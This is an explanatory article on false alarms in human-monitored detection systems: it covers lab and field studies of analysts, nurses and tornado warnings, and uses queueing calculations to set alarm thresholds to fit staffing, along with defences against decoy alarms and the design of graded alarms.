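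People can rely on an automated aid too much or too little. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, people may keep following an aid that is right less than about 75% of the time, even when they would do better to ignore it. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* found that people relied too little on a much better aid. The aid had a d′ of 3 and displayed its level of certainty, but people used its advice so little that the human-aid teams did worse than pairs of people do.

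Even an alarm that the operator dismisses at once can interrupt other work. In four experiments with a cockpit traffic display, Colcombe found that more false alarms made people worse at a tracking task and at remembering information. Sound alarms were especially distracting.

### Security analysts

Very few controlled experiments involve cybersecurity alarms. For *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, Layman and Roden recruited 52 people at the University of North Carolina Wilmington through computing mailing lists, two security courses and the university's IT security office. Participants played junior analysts and chose whether to escalate each alarm to a senior analyst or dismiss it. The alarms reported "impossible travel", such as one account logging in from Seattle and Moscow less than two hours apart. A guide explained the harmless causes,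 including virtual private networks, which make a user appear to be somewhere else.

Each group saw 50 alarms, of which 25 (50%) were false in one group and 43 (86%) in the other. Nobody told participants these rates or whether their decisions were right. After excluding one person who failed an attention check, the researchers compared 25 participants with 26.

| | 50% of alarms false | 86% of alarms false |
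|---|---|---|
| Real alarms escalated (median) | 83% | 86% |
| Escalated alarms that were real (median) | 80% | 33% |
| Time for the whole task (median) | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |
| All decisions that were correct (mean) | 75% | 76% |

Layman and Roden conclude that a high share of false alarms makes analysts less precise, but most of the drop in precision comes from the mix of alarms. On average, the first group escalated 78% of real alarms and, judging by its precision, about a fifth of false ones. If the second group had escalated at the same rates, only about 40% of its escalations would have been real, because it faced six false alarms for every real one. The actual average was 42%. This suggests that the second group was about as good at telling real alarms from false ones, as does its share of correct decisions. Senior analysts would still have received far more false escalations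 from the second group.

The extra time the second group spent on each alarm, 21 seconds compared with 16 in the first, is harder to dismiss. Seeing only seven real attacks may have made it harder to learn what one looks like. Layman and Roden cite an earlier experiment by Dutt and colleagues, in which people trained on a set with 52% attacks later caught more attacks and made fewer false accusations than those trained on a set with 12%. Roden (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance*, suggests instead that a stream of false alarms teaches analysts what normal activity looks like and makes abnormal activity easier to notice.

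The experiment gives only weak evidence that analysts still catch attacks when 86% of alarms are false. Participants escalated an average of 78% of real alarms in the first group and 69% in the second. With so few people, and only seven real alarms each in the second group, a true drop of that size could easily fail to reach statistical significance. One participant in the second group reported escalating many doubtful alarms "so that a threat would not go unnoticed", but an analyst with a queue of several hundred and a supervisor who complains about needless escalations might dismiss them instead. The share of false alarms can also be higher in practice. Roden reports that the university's own monitoring system raised about 100 alarms a day, but there were only two to four real incidents.

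### Nurses on camera

In a 2015 study, Christopher Bonafide's team at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia filmed 36 nurses at work to time their responses to alarms. Of about 5,000 alarms, 87% of those in intensive care and 99% of those on an ordinary ward were non-actionable. The more non-actionable alarms a patient had set off in the previous two hours, the longer nurses took to respond to that patient's next one. Alarm fatigue would produce this delay, but so would sensible judgment, because when a child's slipped sensor has set off many alarms, the next alarm probably has the same cause.

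The team's larger study, in 2017, followed 38 nurses through more than 11,000 alarms on a ward. This time, the number of recent non-actionable alarms made no detectable difference to response time. Nurses typically took about ten minutes to respond to an alarm, but about one minute when the monitor signalled a lethal heart rhythm. They were roughly three times as fast when they had only one patient, and also faster when the patient had earlier needed treatment after an alarm. Nurses with less than a year's experience responded about twice as fast as the others. Each further hour of a shift added about 15% to the response time.

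For the Dutch study *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017) put cameras in the single rooms of ten premature babies for a total of 99 days. They recorded about 5,450 critical alarms, which also went to the nurses' handheld devices. A nurse was already in the room for about a third of the alarms, and came within 90 seconds for only 26% of the rest.

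The nurses' responses depended on the type of alarm, how long it lasted, and the baby's condition. In a questionnaire, most said that critical alarms were clinically relevant, but only 23% said they went straight to the room. They looked at the handheld device first and considered the baby's history. The odds of a visit were 47% higher for a slow heart rate than for low oxygen, and 65% lower for a ventilator alarm. The odds rose by 15% for each extra 20 seconds an alarm lasted. Nurses came faster to unstable babies and more slowly to chronically ill ones.

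Waiting to see whether the alarm stops is a reasonable rule on that unit, because half of the low-oxygen alarms ended within ten seconds. Waiting is risky when the alarm continues, however. Joshi and colleagues cite research linking oxygen dips of more than a minute in very premature babies with death and disability. The study cannot show whether nurses skipped the right alarms because it classified alarms as relevant based on what staff did, as the labelling rules at the Charité did.

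Intensive-care nurses in Taiwan described similar habits in *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* (Lu, Kuo and colleagues, 2024). The 15 nurses said they hurried to red alarms, and one explained that new nurses keep the standard limits but learn to widen them for stable patients. Another might ignore an alarm that rang too often, reset its limits later, and treat further ringing as a sign of real trouble. A nurse who resets limits this way changes the threshold for individual patients, with no record of what the old limits would have caught.

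### The Enbridge pipeline spill

Experience can also lead people to explain an alarm wrongly. On 25 July 2010, a crude oil pipeline owned by the Canadian company Enbridge broke near Marshall, Michigan, during a planned shutdown. Alarms in the Edmonton control room showed falling pressure and, once the pumps restarted, much more oil entering the line than leaving it.

Controllers knew that such a mismatch could have a harmless cause. When pressure falls in a pipeline, some of the oil can turn to vapour and leave a gap, known as *column separation*, which closes as the pumps refill the line. The staff decided that this was the cause and twice restarted the pumps to fill the gap. The National Transportation Safety Board found that more than 17 hours passed before they learned of the leak, when a local gas company employee phoned to report oil on the ground. By then about 840,000 gallons had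 escaped, 81% of it during the two restarts.

The operators at the Australian gas plant ignored their alarms, but the Enbridge staff discussed theirs, consulted a specialist on the leak detection system, and fitted each new alarm into the explanation they already had. They exceeded the ten minutes that company procedure allowed for ruling out a leak before shutting the line down. A lower threshold would not have helped, because the alarms had already sounded and the staff would have taken more of them as signs of more column separation. The controllers needed a reading that would differ between column separation and a leak, or someone on the ground to look.

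Security analysts face the same risk when harmless activity sets off alarms. If the nightly backup has set off an alarm 200 times, the same alarm will look like the backup to an analyst on the night an intruder copies those files.

### Missing rare targets

Checking an alarm is a search for something rare, and people are worse at finding targets that seldom appear, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures resembling X-rays of luggage. Volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

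Training does not remove the effect. Wolfe's team later tested 125 newly trained US airport screeners on simulated bags. The screeners detected more threats when half of the bags held one than when at most one in 20 did, partly because people demand more evidence before reporting something they rarely see and stop searching for it sooner. Under the formula for β, demanding more evidence for rare threats is the right choice if a miss is no worse than a false alarm. An airport considers a miss far worse, so it wants its screeners to resist the tendency. In the same study, a short run of bags with many threats, with feedback on every answer, improved detection when threats became rare again.

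Layman and Roden describe a similar result with email. Sawyer and Hancock found that people became worse at spotting malicious messages as those messages became rarer, with a clear decline when only 1% were malicious.

For someone checking alarms, the base rate is the precision, meaning the share of alarms that are real. At a threshold of 3, the grid company's analysts would see one attack for about every 1,600 alarms, a much lower rate than in any of these experiments. If they missed 30% of the attacks that raised an alarm, the detector and analysts together would catch 59% of attacks, compared with 84% for the detector alone. The detector's hit rate therefore overstates how many attacks staff will stop. The analysts' miss rate could be lower than 30%, since they can take minutes over a log while the volunteers took seconds over a picture, or higher, since attacks are so much rarer than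 the targets in the experiments.

### Tornado warnings and sepsis alarms

About three-quarters of US tornado warnings are false, so public warnings should be the clearest example of the cry-wolf effect. In *The Problem of False Alarms*, Schneier (2012) quotes the meteorologist Mike Smith, who argued that frequent sirens had been "training" the people of Joplin, Missouri, not to act on them. A tornado killed more than 150 people there in 2011.

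In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared tornadoes across the United States and found that where the share of false warnings was one standard deviation higher, a tornado could be expected to kill 12% to 29% more people. They noted that earlier research had found little evidence of such an effect. Their comparison uses actual deaths instead of stated intentions, but places with more false warnings may differ in other ways that affect tornado deaths.

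Surveys of residents disagree. Trainor and colleagues found in 2015 that people in counties with more false warnings were less likely to have taken shelter, but how often people thought warnings were false made no difference. In 2019 Lim, Liu and Egnoto surveyed more than 4,000 people in the southeastern states and found that a county's record did not predict whether they took shelter. People who believed more warnings were false said they were more likely to take shelter. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) still concludes that warnings about hazards with many false alarms prompt less action over time.

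Any effect is probably small compared with the one in the Berlin laboratory, perhaps because of the workload. A household might receive a few tornado warnings a year, while a nurse or security analyst may receive more alarms than that in an hour. Each tornado warning also takes minutes to obey, and ignoring a real one could be fatal.

Hospitals provide the strongest evidence that staff can act usefully on an imprecise alarm. In 2024, Arabi and colleagues published a randomised trial of electronic sepsis screening that covered about 60,000 patients on 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals. Software checked breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state, and raised an alarm when at least two were abnormal. The alarms were silent everywhere at first. Wards then switched them on in random order, so the researchers could compare wards with and without alarms during the same weeks.

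About one patient in seven triggered an alarm, far more than would have died without one, so staff must have checked many patients who were not in great danger. Doctors still responded to the alarms by ordering more blood lactate tests, which help detect sepsis, and giving intravenous fluids about twice as often. After statistical adjustment, patients on wards with live alarms were 15% less likely to die in hospital within 90 days.

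The result depends on the adjustment, because conditions changed as more wards went live, and the trial overlapped with the Covid pandemic. Wards with live alarms also had more emergency resuscitation calls, more patients starting dialysis and more gut infections with *Clostridioides difficile*, which often follow antibiotic treatment. The trial did not compare thresholds, so a stricter score might have saved as many lives with fewer alarms. The result is still evidence that an alarm with many false positives can be useful. The check was brief, staff knew what to do next, and it could still help a patient in danger.

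### Fatigue, good sense or lack of time

There are three competing explanations for why people answer fewer alarms when most are false, and each suggests a different remedy. People may become desensitised and stop reacting to the sound. They may conclude correctly that responding is not worth much effort when alarms are nearly always false. Or they may believe the alarm but have no time to respond.

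Desensitisation should grow with exposure and persist even when checking is easy. The Berlin experiments are evidence against it over short periods. Participants who could check alarms kept doing so even though 90% were false, and they became slightly less likely to ignore them in the second half. The experiments did not test the effect of years on a ward. Experienced nurses in Philadelphia were slower to respond than new ones, as desensitisation predicts, but they had also had more time to learn which alarms matter. Responses to lethal rhythms were much faster, so whatever had dulled the nurses' reaction to ordinary alarms had not dulled it to all alarms.

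Rational discounting explains why responses follow precision so closely, why a patient's own record of false alarms matters, and why nurses wait for short alarms to stop. It cannot explain probability matching, or why people made so little use of advice from an aid with a d′ of 3. Whether discounting is rational also depends on the consequences of a miss. In Manzey's first experiment, people who ignored every alarm at a precision of 10% maximised their bonus, but the same behaviour would be disastrous in a plant where a miss could kill someone. The researchers therefore recommend that where operators cannot check an alarm and misses are much worse than false alarms, the organisation should order them to respond to every alarm, as airlines do with collision warnings.

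Lack of time is the explanation with the most consistent support. In Berlin, adding one task brought back the cry-wolf effect, and nurses with a single patient responded much faster than those with several. Earlier research that Manzey and colleagues cite also found that a heavier workload made people ignore more alarms. Lowering the threshold adds work as well as false alarms, and the number of people on duty limits how much of that work can be done.

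The explanations can all be true of one operator on one night, and a site can't tell them apart from response times alone. It can learn more by changing one thing at a time. If the grid company's analysts answer more alarms when the screen shows each user's recent logins beside the alarm, with the threshold and staffing unchanged, then doubt about the alarms, or the effort of resolving it, was holding them back. If they answer more only when a second analyst joins the shift, they were short of time, and better evidence on the screen will help only as far as it makes each check quicker.

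## Setting the threshold to fit the number of people on duty

The cost rule, which weighs a missed attack against a wasted check, assumes that somebody checks every alarm. Many sites have far more alarms than their staff can check. Such a site has to work out how many alarms its staff can check in time, then choose a threshold that produces no more than that.

### The load at a working centre

Between April 2018 and August 2020, the network monitor at the Illinois supercomputing centre raised an average of 134,738 alarms a day for a security team of nine. The centre then improved its rules and installed a system that automatically blocks the sources of some alarms, and the average fell to 24,965 between December 2020 and July 2022. The blocking system dealt with 45% of those, leaving about 13,800 a day for people, or one every six seconds. At ten minutes each, these would have required 96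 analysts on duty at all times.

Yang and colleagues traced 27% of the later period's 14.4 million alarms to failed attempts and 49% to benign triggers, and could not explain the other 24%. The blocking system had already handled the failed attempts and some of the benign triggers, so benign triggers made up about 57% of the alarms people still had to check. About 2.7 million alarms came from security firms testing the centre's defences at its request, and another 2.7 million were notices unrelated to attacks, mostly about logging failures. The most persistent apparent attacker, active on 573 days, was an undocumented scanner that a member of the security team had set up to test the blocking system.

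Real attacks produced few of these alarms. On the day someone used an internal account to mine cryptocurrency, the centre's monitor raised 24,921 alarms, one of which concerned the mining. Another attack accounted for 18 of 124,154 alarms. Four successful attacks were invisible to the network alarms. Users reported two of them, and other tools or people outside the team uncovered the other two.

Analysts also took time to reach important alarms. In the November 2021 break-in, the first alarm came at 03:44 and an analyst acted at 07:11, almost three and a half hours later. The centre is staffed around the clock, but with fewer people at night. Its records over 20 years show that more attacks began outside working hours than during them, but most were discovered during working hours, with a peak between eight and ten in the morning. Attacks were discovered most often on Mondays and least often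 on Sundays.

Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 practitioners before interviewing them, and 12 agreed that intrusion detectors raise an overwhelming number of alarms, while four disagreed. The practitioners who received more than 100,000 alarms a day worked for large organisations with fewer than 20 analysts. One interviewee put the share of false positives at 99% and added that "we still have to look at them". Most of these were benign triggers, which are alarms set off by legitimate activity. For example, one monitoring company had a customer that sold a product called a drop table, and every sale set off an alarm for a database attack because "drop table" is also a database command. The analysts could not switch the rule off, since a real attack would trigger it too.

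The 2013 theft from Target shows how much damage can follow one unheeded alarm. The detection software had rated the alarm high-risk and could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security staff had disabled that function. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the staff may have been sceptical of the tool. It is unclear how many other alarms they were handling at the time, so the case cannot show whether distrust or lack of time mattered more.

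### A queue with one analyst

Suppose the grid company keeps one analyst on duty at all times, and a check takes ten minutes on average. The analyst can examine at most six alarms an hour, or 144 a day, but a threshold of 2 produces 2,275 alarms a day. An analyst who picks alarms at random will examine 6% of them and catch about 6% of attacks, although 98% of attacks raise an alarm. Ndichu and colleagues define the *uninvestigated rate* as the share of alarms on which nobody makes a decision, which is 94% here.

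A threshold of 3 looks manageable, because it produces 135 alarms a day, nine below the ceiling. But alarms do not arrive evenly. When several come close together they have to wait, and an analyst who is busy 94% of the time has little slack in which to catch up. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives the size of the delay. If λ is the number of alarms that arrive in an hour and μ is the number the analyst can check in an hour, then

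average wait = (λ/μ) / (μ − λ)

share of alarms that wait longer than t hours = (λ/μ) × e^(−(μ − λ)t)

At a threshold of 3, about 5.63 alarms arrive per hour and staff can handle 6, so the average wait is about 2.5 hours. At a threshold of 3.5, 0.97 alarms arrive per hour and the average wait is about two minutes. If alarms arrive faster than staff can handle them, the queue grows without limit.

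The harm from a delay in checking an alarm depends on how fast the attack does its damage. If a check helps only when it begins within an hour of the alarm, the share of attacks checked in time is the hit rate multiplied by the share of alarms that wait less than an hour.

| Threshold | Alarms a day | Analysts needed to keep pace | Average wait | Attacks that raise an alarm | Attacks examined within an hour |
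|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,275 | 15.8 | no limit | 98% | 6% at best |
| 2.5 | 621 | 4.3 | no limit | 93% | 22% at best |
| 3 | 135 | 0.94 | 2.5 hours | 84% | 30% |
| 3.1 | 97 | 0.67 | 20 minutes | 82% | 74% |
| 3.2 | 69 | 0.48 | 9 minutes | 79% | 77% |
| 3.5 | 23 | 0.16 | 2 minutes | 69% | 69% |
| 4 | 3 | 0.02 | under a minute | 50% | 50% |

The figures for 2 and 2.5 assume that the analyst ignores the queue and picks at random among recent alarms. An analyst who worked through the backlog in order would soon be examining only alarms that were at least an hour old.

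Raising the threshold from 3 to 3.5 means that fewer attacks raise an alarm, but the share of all attacks that someone examines in time rises from 30% to 69%. The best setting is about 3.2, which leaves the analyst free for about half of each shift. Lowering the threshold to 3 to fill that free time, which a manager may see as waste, would more than halve the number of attacks examined in time.

The formulas assume that alarms arrive independently at a steady average rate, that one analyst takes them in order, and that check times follow an exponential distribution, in which most checks are short and a few are very long. If every check took exactly ten minutes, the average wait at a threshold of 3 would halve to about 75 minutes. Other conditions usually make waits longer than the model predicts. Alarms come in bursts, and analysts take breaks and have to deal with the attacks they find.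 At the Illinois centre, 65% of attacks took two or more people to investigate. If an incident occupied the grid company's analyst for eight hours at a threshold of 3.2, 23 alarms would pile up and take about seven more hours to clear.

The ten minutes is an assumption too, and a site will struggle to find a better figure in the literature. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of security operations, notes that there is no standard way to measure analysts' effort. Published figures mostly record the time until an alarm is closed, which includes the wait, but a queueing calculation needs the minutes of work. The model's estimates, which senior practitioners reviewed, assign 20% of the effort to initial triage, 50% to analysis and 30% to writing it up. If the grid company's checks divide the same way, an analyst who didn't have to write anything up could examine 205 alarms a day instead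 of 144.

A site can also estimate its capacity from its own records. *Organizational Security Resource Estimation via Vulnerability Queueing* (2026) did this for tickets about software weaknesses, using only the times at which each ticket opened and closed. Its estimates of the number of people at work were within about 7% of the comparison figures, but one estimate of tickets closed per day was 28% too low. The estimated headcount stayed near 110 while the number of tickets closed fell from about 33 a day to about 14, a drop that a staff list alone would not have shown.

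### The detector and the analyst as one system

Sorkin and Woods showed that a detector and its operator can perform much better together when designers adjust the alarm threshold to the operator's workload. Designers usually choose the threshold that gives the detector alone the best balance of hits and false alarms, which Sorkin and Woods found is not the best setting for the two together.

The grid company can set a lower threshold if an analyst checks each alarm, but how much lower depends on how much time its analysts have. Suppose the detector could disconnect a substation by itself, each needless disconnection cost $50,000, and each missed attack cost Erbacher's average of $3.92 million. The cost rule would give a threshold of 4.36, at which the detector catches 36% of attacks. If an analyst checks each alarm before anyone disconnects anything, a false alarm costs only $10, for ten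 minutes of work at $60 an hour. The best threshold falls to 2.23 and the detector catches 96% of attacks, but it also raises about 1,290 alarms a day, which would take nine analysts on duty at all times. With one analyst and a one-hour deadline, the best threshold is 3.2.

This calculation assumes that the analyst always recognises an attack. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, worked out how much a person and a yes-or-no alarm can achieve together when both make mistakes and the person has some independent information about the event. The person should demand less evidence when the alarm sounds and more when it is silent. With the best possible adjustment, the d′ of the pair is roughly

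√(H² + A² − 0.3HA)

where H is the d′ of the person and A that of the alarm. If both are 1, the pair reaches about 1.3. If the person's is 1 and the alarm's is 2, the pair reaches 2.06, so the person adds almost nothing. The benefit is greatest when the two are about equally good. When they are far apart, a modest error in how much the person trusts the alarm can make the pair worse than its better member alone. A company with an excellent detector therefore gains little from an analyst who makes a quick judgment with poor information, and may lose by it.

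Meyer and Kuchar assume that the person's information is independent of the alarm's. *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays* (Elvers and Elrif, 1997) reports an experiment in which people and an automatic alarm monitored a system together. Performance fell as their information overlapped more, and the alarm's benefits did not always outweigh its drawbacks. Elvers and Elrif thought that overlap was probably more typical than independence in real life. An analyst who rereads the log entry that triggered the alarm is therefore unlikely to add much. Phoning the engineer whose account logged in at three in the morning takes longer and uses up more of the 144 checks, but it provides information the detector did not have.

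A ratio of false alarms to misses chosen where threats are common would not transfer to a system where they are rare. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, recommend tolerating extra false alarms, because student pilots detected conflicts more accurately and flew better with four false alarms for each miss than with equal numbers. But more than half of the aircraft in that experiment were real conflicts, whereas the grid company would have thousands of false alarms for each miss even at a threshold of 3.2. The effect on flying is also unsettled, because earlier experiments that varied the threshold had found no clear pattern in how well people did their other work.

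### Making the decisions in order

The company should first work out how long staff have to recognise an attack. This deadline is the time between the first alarm and serious damage, minus the time staff need to stop the attack once they have recognised it. The shorter the deadline, the higher the best threshold. With one analyst and a deadline of a day, the best threshold is about 3.0, and the analyst examines 84% of attacks in time. With a deadline of an hour, the best threshold is 3.2 and the analyst examines 77% in time. With 15 minutes, the best threshold is 3.4 and the share falls to 67%.

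The next step is to count the people on duty at each hour, including only the time they can spend on alarms. Covering one post around the clock takes at least five employees working 40-hour weeks, allowing for holidays and sickness.

The alarm budget depends on the deadline and the number of analysts. If the company requires that 98% of alarms wait less than an hour, the second queueing formula gives a budget of about 68 alarms a day for one analyst, less than half of the 144 the analyst could examine with no deadline. The company then lowers the threshold until the detector produces 68 alarms a day in silent running on the company's network. If the detector's scores follow the assumed curves, that threshold is 3.2.

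The company can judge whether the remaining misses are acceptable only after it has set the threshold to fit its staff. If an attack comes every ten days, the company would examine about 28 a year in time and would miss about eight or reach them too late. If eight is too many, lowering the threshold would only raise that number, so the company needs more staff, faster checks or a better detector.

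At a threshold of 3, adding a second analyst to the same queue cuts the average wait from 2.5 hours to about three minutes. The company can then lower the threshold, but each further analyst brings a smaller benefit. The table uses the standard extension of the formulas to several analysts, keeps the one-hour deadline, and assumes an analyst costs $60 an hour, or about $526,000 a year for one post.

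| Analysts on duty | Best threshold | Alarms a day | Attacks examined within an hour | Cost of each extra attack examined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.20 | 69 | 77% | $19,000 |
| 2 | 2.90 | 187 | 86% | $170,000 |
| 3 | 2.73 | 317 | 89% | $400,000 |
| 4 | 2.61 | 453 | 91% | $700,000 |

If one missed attack in ten would succeed, at an average cost of $3.92 million, examining an attack in time is worth about $392,000. The second analyst is clearly worth paying for, the third roughly breaks even, and the fourth is not worth the cost. Analysts will also fail to recognise some or all of the extra attacks, so every figure in the last column is too low.

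The alternatives may be cheaper. Halving the time per check to five minutes would raise the share of attacks examined in time from 77% to 86%, as much as a second analyst would. Removing benign triggers at their source also helps, because it lowers the number of alarms at every threshold. If the company could find a detector with a d′ of 5 instead of 4, the share would rise to 94% at the same threshold, still with one analyst. A company that can afford none of these has to accept the misses and should spend the money it has on limiting the damage from attacks.

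### Busy hours

The calculations so far spread alarms evenly over the day. Suppose instead that two-thirds of the 135 alarms at a threshold of 3 arrive during an eight-hour working day. The analyst can examine 48 of those 90 before the shift ends, and the other 42 take about 13 hours of the evening and night to clear. An alarm for a mid-afternoon attack might not be examined until late evening.

*PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) simulates this problem for Pix, Brazil's instant payment system. A bank can hold a suspicious transfer for 30 minutes by day or 60 at night. If nobody has reviewed it by then, the payment goes through and the bank cannot reverse it. The paper compares a fixed threshold with one that rises as the review queue lengthens. The fixed rule also refuses the highest-scoring transfers without review.

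| Analysts | Alarms that expired, fixed threshold | Alarms that expired, queue-aware threshold | Stolen money lost, fixed threshold | Stolen money lost, queue-aware threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2% | 1% | 13% | 22% |
| 5 | 19% | 1% | 18% | 22% |
| 4 | 59% | 3% | 29% | 24% |
| 3 | 77% | 12% | 34% | 32% |

Under the fixed threshold, losing one analyst in six raised the share of expired alarms from 2% to 19%. With the full team, however, the fixed rule lost less money because it refused the most suspicious transfers without using analysts' time. That advantage disappeared when the team shrank to three or four. The queue-aware rule appeared better with four analysts, but ten more simulation runs did not confirm this. The median review time of six minutes and the analysts' accuracy are assumptions, so the pattern is more trustworthy than the percentages.

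Matching staff hours to the arrival of alarms helped more than either rule. Under the fixed rule, 52% of alarms expired when the six analysts' hours were spread evenly over the day, but 2% expired when the same number of hours followed the daily pattern of payments. The Illinois centre might also benefit from moving some working hours to nights and Sundays, when attacks are less likely to be discovered. The right schedule for a site follows the times when alarms arrive, or when attacks happen if the site has enough records to know.

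Large centres can run closer to capacity than small ones because a big team clears random bursts of alarms quickly. Shah, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Two Can Play That Game*, studied a centre at the US Army Research Laboratory that received an average of 1,919 alarms an hour and could give 1,920 a quick first inspection, so it ran at 99.95% of capacity. If every inspection takes the same time, the standard queueing formula gives an average wait of only about half an hour.

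But with spare capacity of only one alarm an hour, the centre would need 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, to clear a backlog of 1,000 alarms left by a sensor failure or an absent analyst. The laboratory regards an average wait of more than four hours as unacceptable, so the researchers' model let the centre call in up to ten extra analysts in any hour, with a limit of 28,800 extra inspections every two weeks. The researchers trained software to decide when to use this reserve through reinforcement learning, a method based on trial and error.

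### Decoy alarms

An attacker can set off harmless alarms on purpose so that the real one waits in the queue or goes unread. Huang and Zhu (2021), in *RADAMS*, call this an informational denial-of-service attack. Spare capacity is a defence against it, as well as a way to keep waits short. The grid company's analyst has about 75 spare checks a day at a threshold of 3.2, so a little over three extra alarms an hour would make the queue grow for as long as they continued. At a threshold of 3, one extra alarm every two hours would be enough.

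A queue-aware threshold, which rises as the queue lengthens, is a doubtful remedy because a flood of decoys can raise it enough that a real attack with a moderate score no longer sets off an alarm. The simulated thieves in the Pix study did not try this. A site that uses such a rule should limit how far the threshold can rise and call in help when there is a sudden flood.

Shah and colleagues tested whether an attacker could overwhelm the Army centre with extra alarms. Their simulated attacker knew the size of the backlog and of the remaining reserve. It failed as long as it had fewer extra alarms to send than the centre had extra inspections. The researchers then found a different tactic that drained the reserve with little effort by exploiting the way the software rationed it. After they retrained the software against that tactic, it no longer worked, and a further search found no other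 harmful tactic. The result supports keeping a reserve and testing whether the rule for using it lets an attacker waste it. It is weaker evidence about real attackers, who might do something the simulation did not allow.

Huang and Zhu designed software that makes some categories of alarm less noticeable, so that new arrivals interrupt fewer unfinished checks. It uses the results of the analyst's earlier inspections to learn which categories to play down. In simulations it cut the risk from decoys by up to 20%, but they did not test it on real analysts. Like a higher threshold, this strategy causes analysts to overlook some alarms but lets them finish checking more of the others.

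Grouping alarms helps when the decoys share a source, because a thousand alarms about one machine become one case. Automatic blocking, as at the Illinois centre, helps when the source is outside the network and the rule that identifies it is very reliable. Neither method removes decoys that come from many places and look unrelated.

If analysts always finish the high-priority types of alarm before starting the rest, an attacker can flood a high-priority type and hide an attack among the lower-priority alarms. *Get Your Workload in Order* models the choice of order as a game between an auditor with a fixed budget of checks and would-be violators who adapt to the auditor's policy or give up. One earlier model reviewed in *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (2019) sets a maximum budget for each type of alarm, so that no single type can use up all the analysts' time. The grid company could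 do the same by limiting any one type to, say, half of its 68 daily checks and picking alarms at random within a type that exceeds its share. The limit would rarely matter on a normal day, and during a flood the analyst would still reach the other types.

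## Graded alarms that show how likely or urgent a threat is

A *graded alarm* system has two or more thresholds, and each alarm level calls for a different response. This helps analysts who cannot check every alarm decide which to check first. With a single threshold, a score just above it and a score far above it produce the same alarm.

The best single threshold for the grid company, with one analyst and a one-hour deadline, was about 3.2. Suppose it adds a second threshold at 4.

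| Score | Alarms a day | Share of all attacks | Chance that an alarm is real | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | 3 | 50% | 1 in 64 | Check next, ahead of the queue |
| 3.2 to 4 | 66 | 29% | 1 in 2,300 | Check in order of arrival |
| Below 3.2 | none | 21% | | Keep in the log |

The upper level contains about 5% of the alarms and 63% of the attacks that raise one. Checking it first makes little difference on a normal day, because the analyst reaches nearly every alarm within the hour anyway. It matters when the analyst is overloaded. With a lower threshold of 3, the analyst would examine only 30% of attacks in time by taking alarms as they came, but about 62% by checking the upper level first.

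### Probability and urgency

An alarm's level can show how likely a threat is to be real or how soon someone must act if it is. A single scale of low, medium and high often mixes the two. Suppose an analyst at a power grid company gets two alarms at once. One concerns an office laptop that is 60% likely to carry a password-stealing program, and an hour's delay would do little harm. The other concerns a login to a substation's controls that is only 2% likely to be an attacker's, but an attacker could cut the power within ten minutes.

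If the levels rank probability, the substation alarm gets the lower label and analysts handle it after the laptop alarm. If the levels rank urgency, the substation alarm gets the top label, but 49 of every 50 alarms like it are false. Analysts who read "high" as "probably real" will learn to distrust the label, which is the cry-wolf effect. Separate labels for probability and urgency avoid both problems.

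| | Minutes to act | Hours to act |
|---|---|---|
| Probably real | Act at once and check while acting | Investigate during this shift |
| Probably false | Make a quick check now, such as phoning the engineer | Check when the queue is short |

The analyst should phone the engineer first. The call takes two minutes, and the laptop can wait that long.

### Likelihood alarms in the laboratory

Psychologists use the term *likelihood alarm* for an alarm whose levels show how probable a threat is. In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested one with only four participants, who also had to keep a moving cursor on target. According to Wickens and Colcombe, the likelihood alarm improved responses to the alarms when the cursor task was hard, but did not affect how well participants did the cursor task.

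In 2014 Wiczorek and Manzey tested graded alarms on 60 people running the simulated chemical plant from Manzey's cry-wolf experiments. A plain alarm showed a red light for every suspect container, and 43% of its alarms were real. A graded alarm covered the same containers but split them into red alarms, 88% of which were real, and amber warnings, 29% of which were real. When participants had no way to check, they responded to about 70% of the plain alarms, 99% of the red alarms and 31% of the amber warnings. They made fewer wrong decisions with the graded alarm.

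Half of the participants could look at a container's raw data before deciding. For them, the graded alarm no longer improved accuracy, because they checked almost every plain alarm and almost every amber warning, and the data showed whether the warning was right. It did save them time, because they checked only 37% of the red alarms and got more of their other work done. They obeyed the remaining red alarms without checking, although two in every 16 were false. Obeying unchecked alarms at that error rate is tolerable when the response is to repair a container, but not when it is to stop someone in the street.

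In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk tested whether more alarm levels help more. Each of 44 students used a plain alarm, a two-level alarm or a three-level alarm, all with the same lowest threshold, and could not check whether an alarm was correct. Of every 100 containers, 30 were faulty and 68 raised an alarm of some kind. Participants with either graded alarm made significantly fewer needless repairs than those with the plain alarm, but they did not miss significantly fewer faulty containers. Those with three levels responded to most alarms in the upper two and ignored almost all in the lowest, as if the system had a single, higher threshold.

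The same laboratory later tested that possibility by adding a plain alarm with the higher threshold. The error counts in the table are estimates based on how often people answered alarms at each level, assuming they chose at random which ones to answer within a level.

| Alarm | Alarms answered | Faulty containers missed | Needless repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, low threshold | 38 of 68 | 14 | 22 |
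| Two levels | 28 of 68 | 13 | 11 |
| Three levels | 29 of 68 | 10 | 9 |
| Plain, high threshold (later study) | all 34 | 7 | 11 |

In the later study, people with the high-threshold plain alarm missed significantly fewer faulty containers than any other group, even though their detector missed the most. About 69% of its alarms were real, and participants answered every alarm. The researchers concluded that alarms may not need extra levels if designers set the threshold higher.

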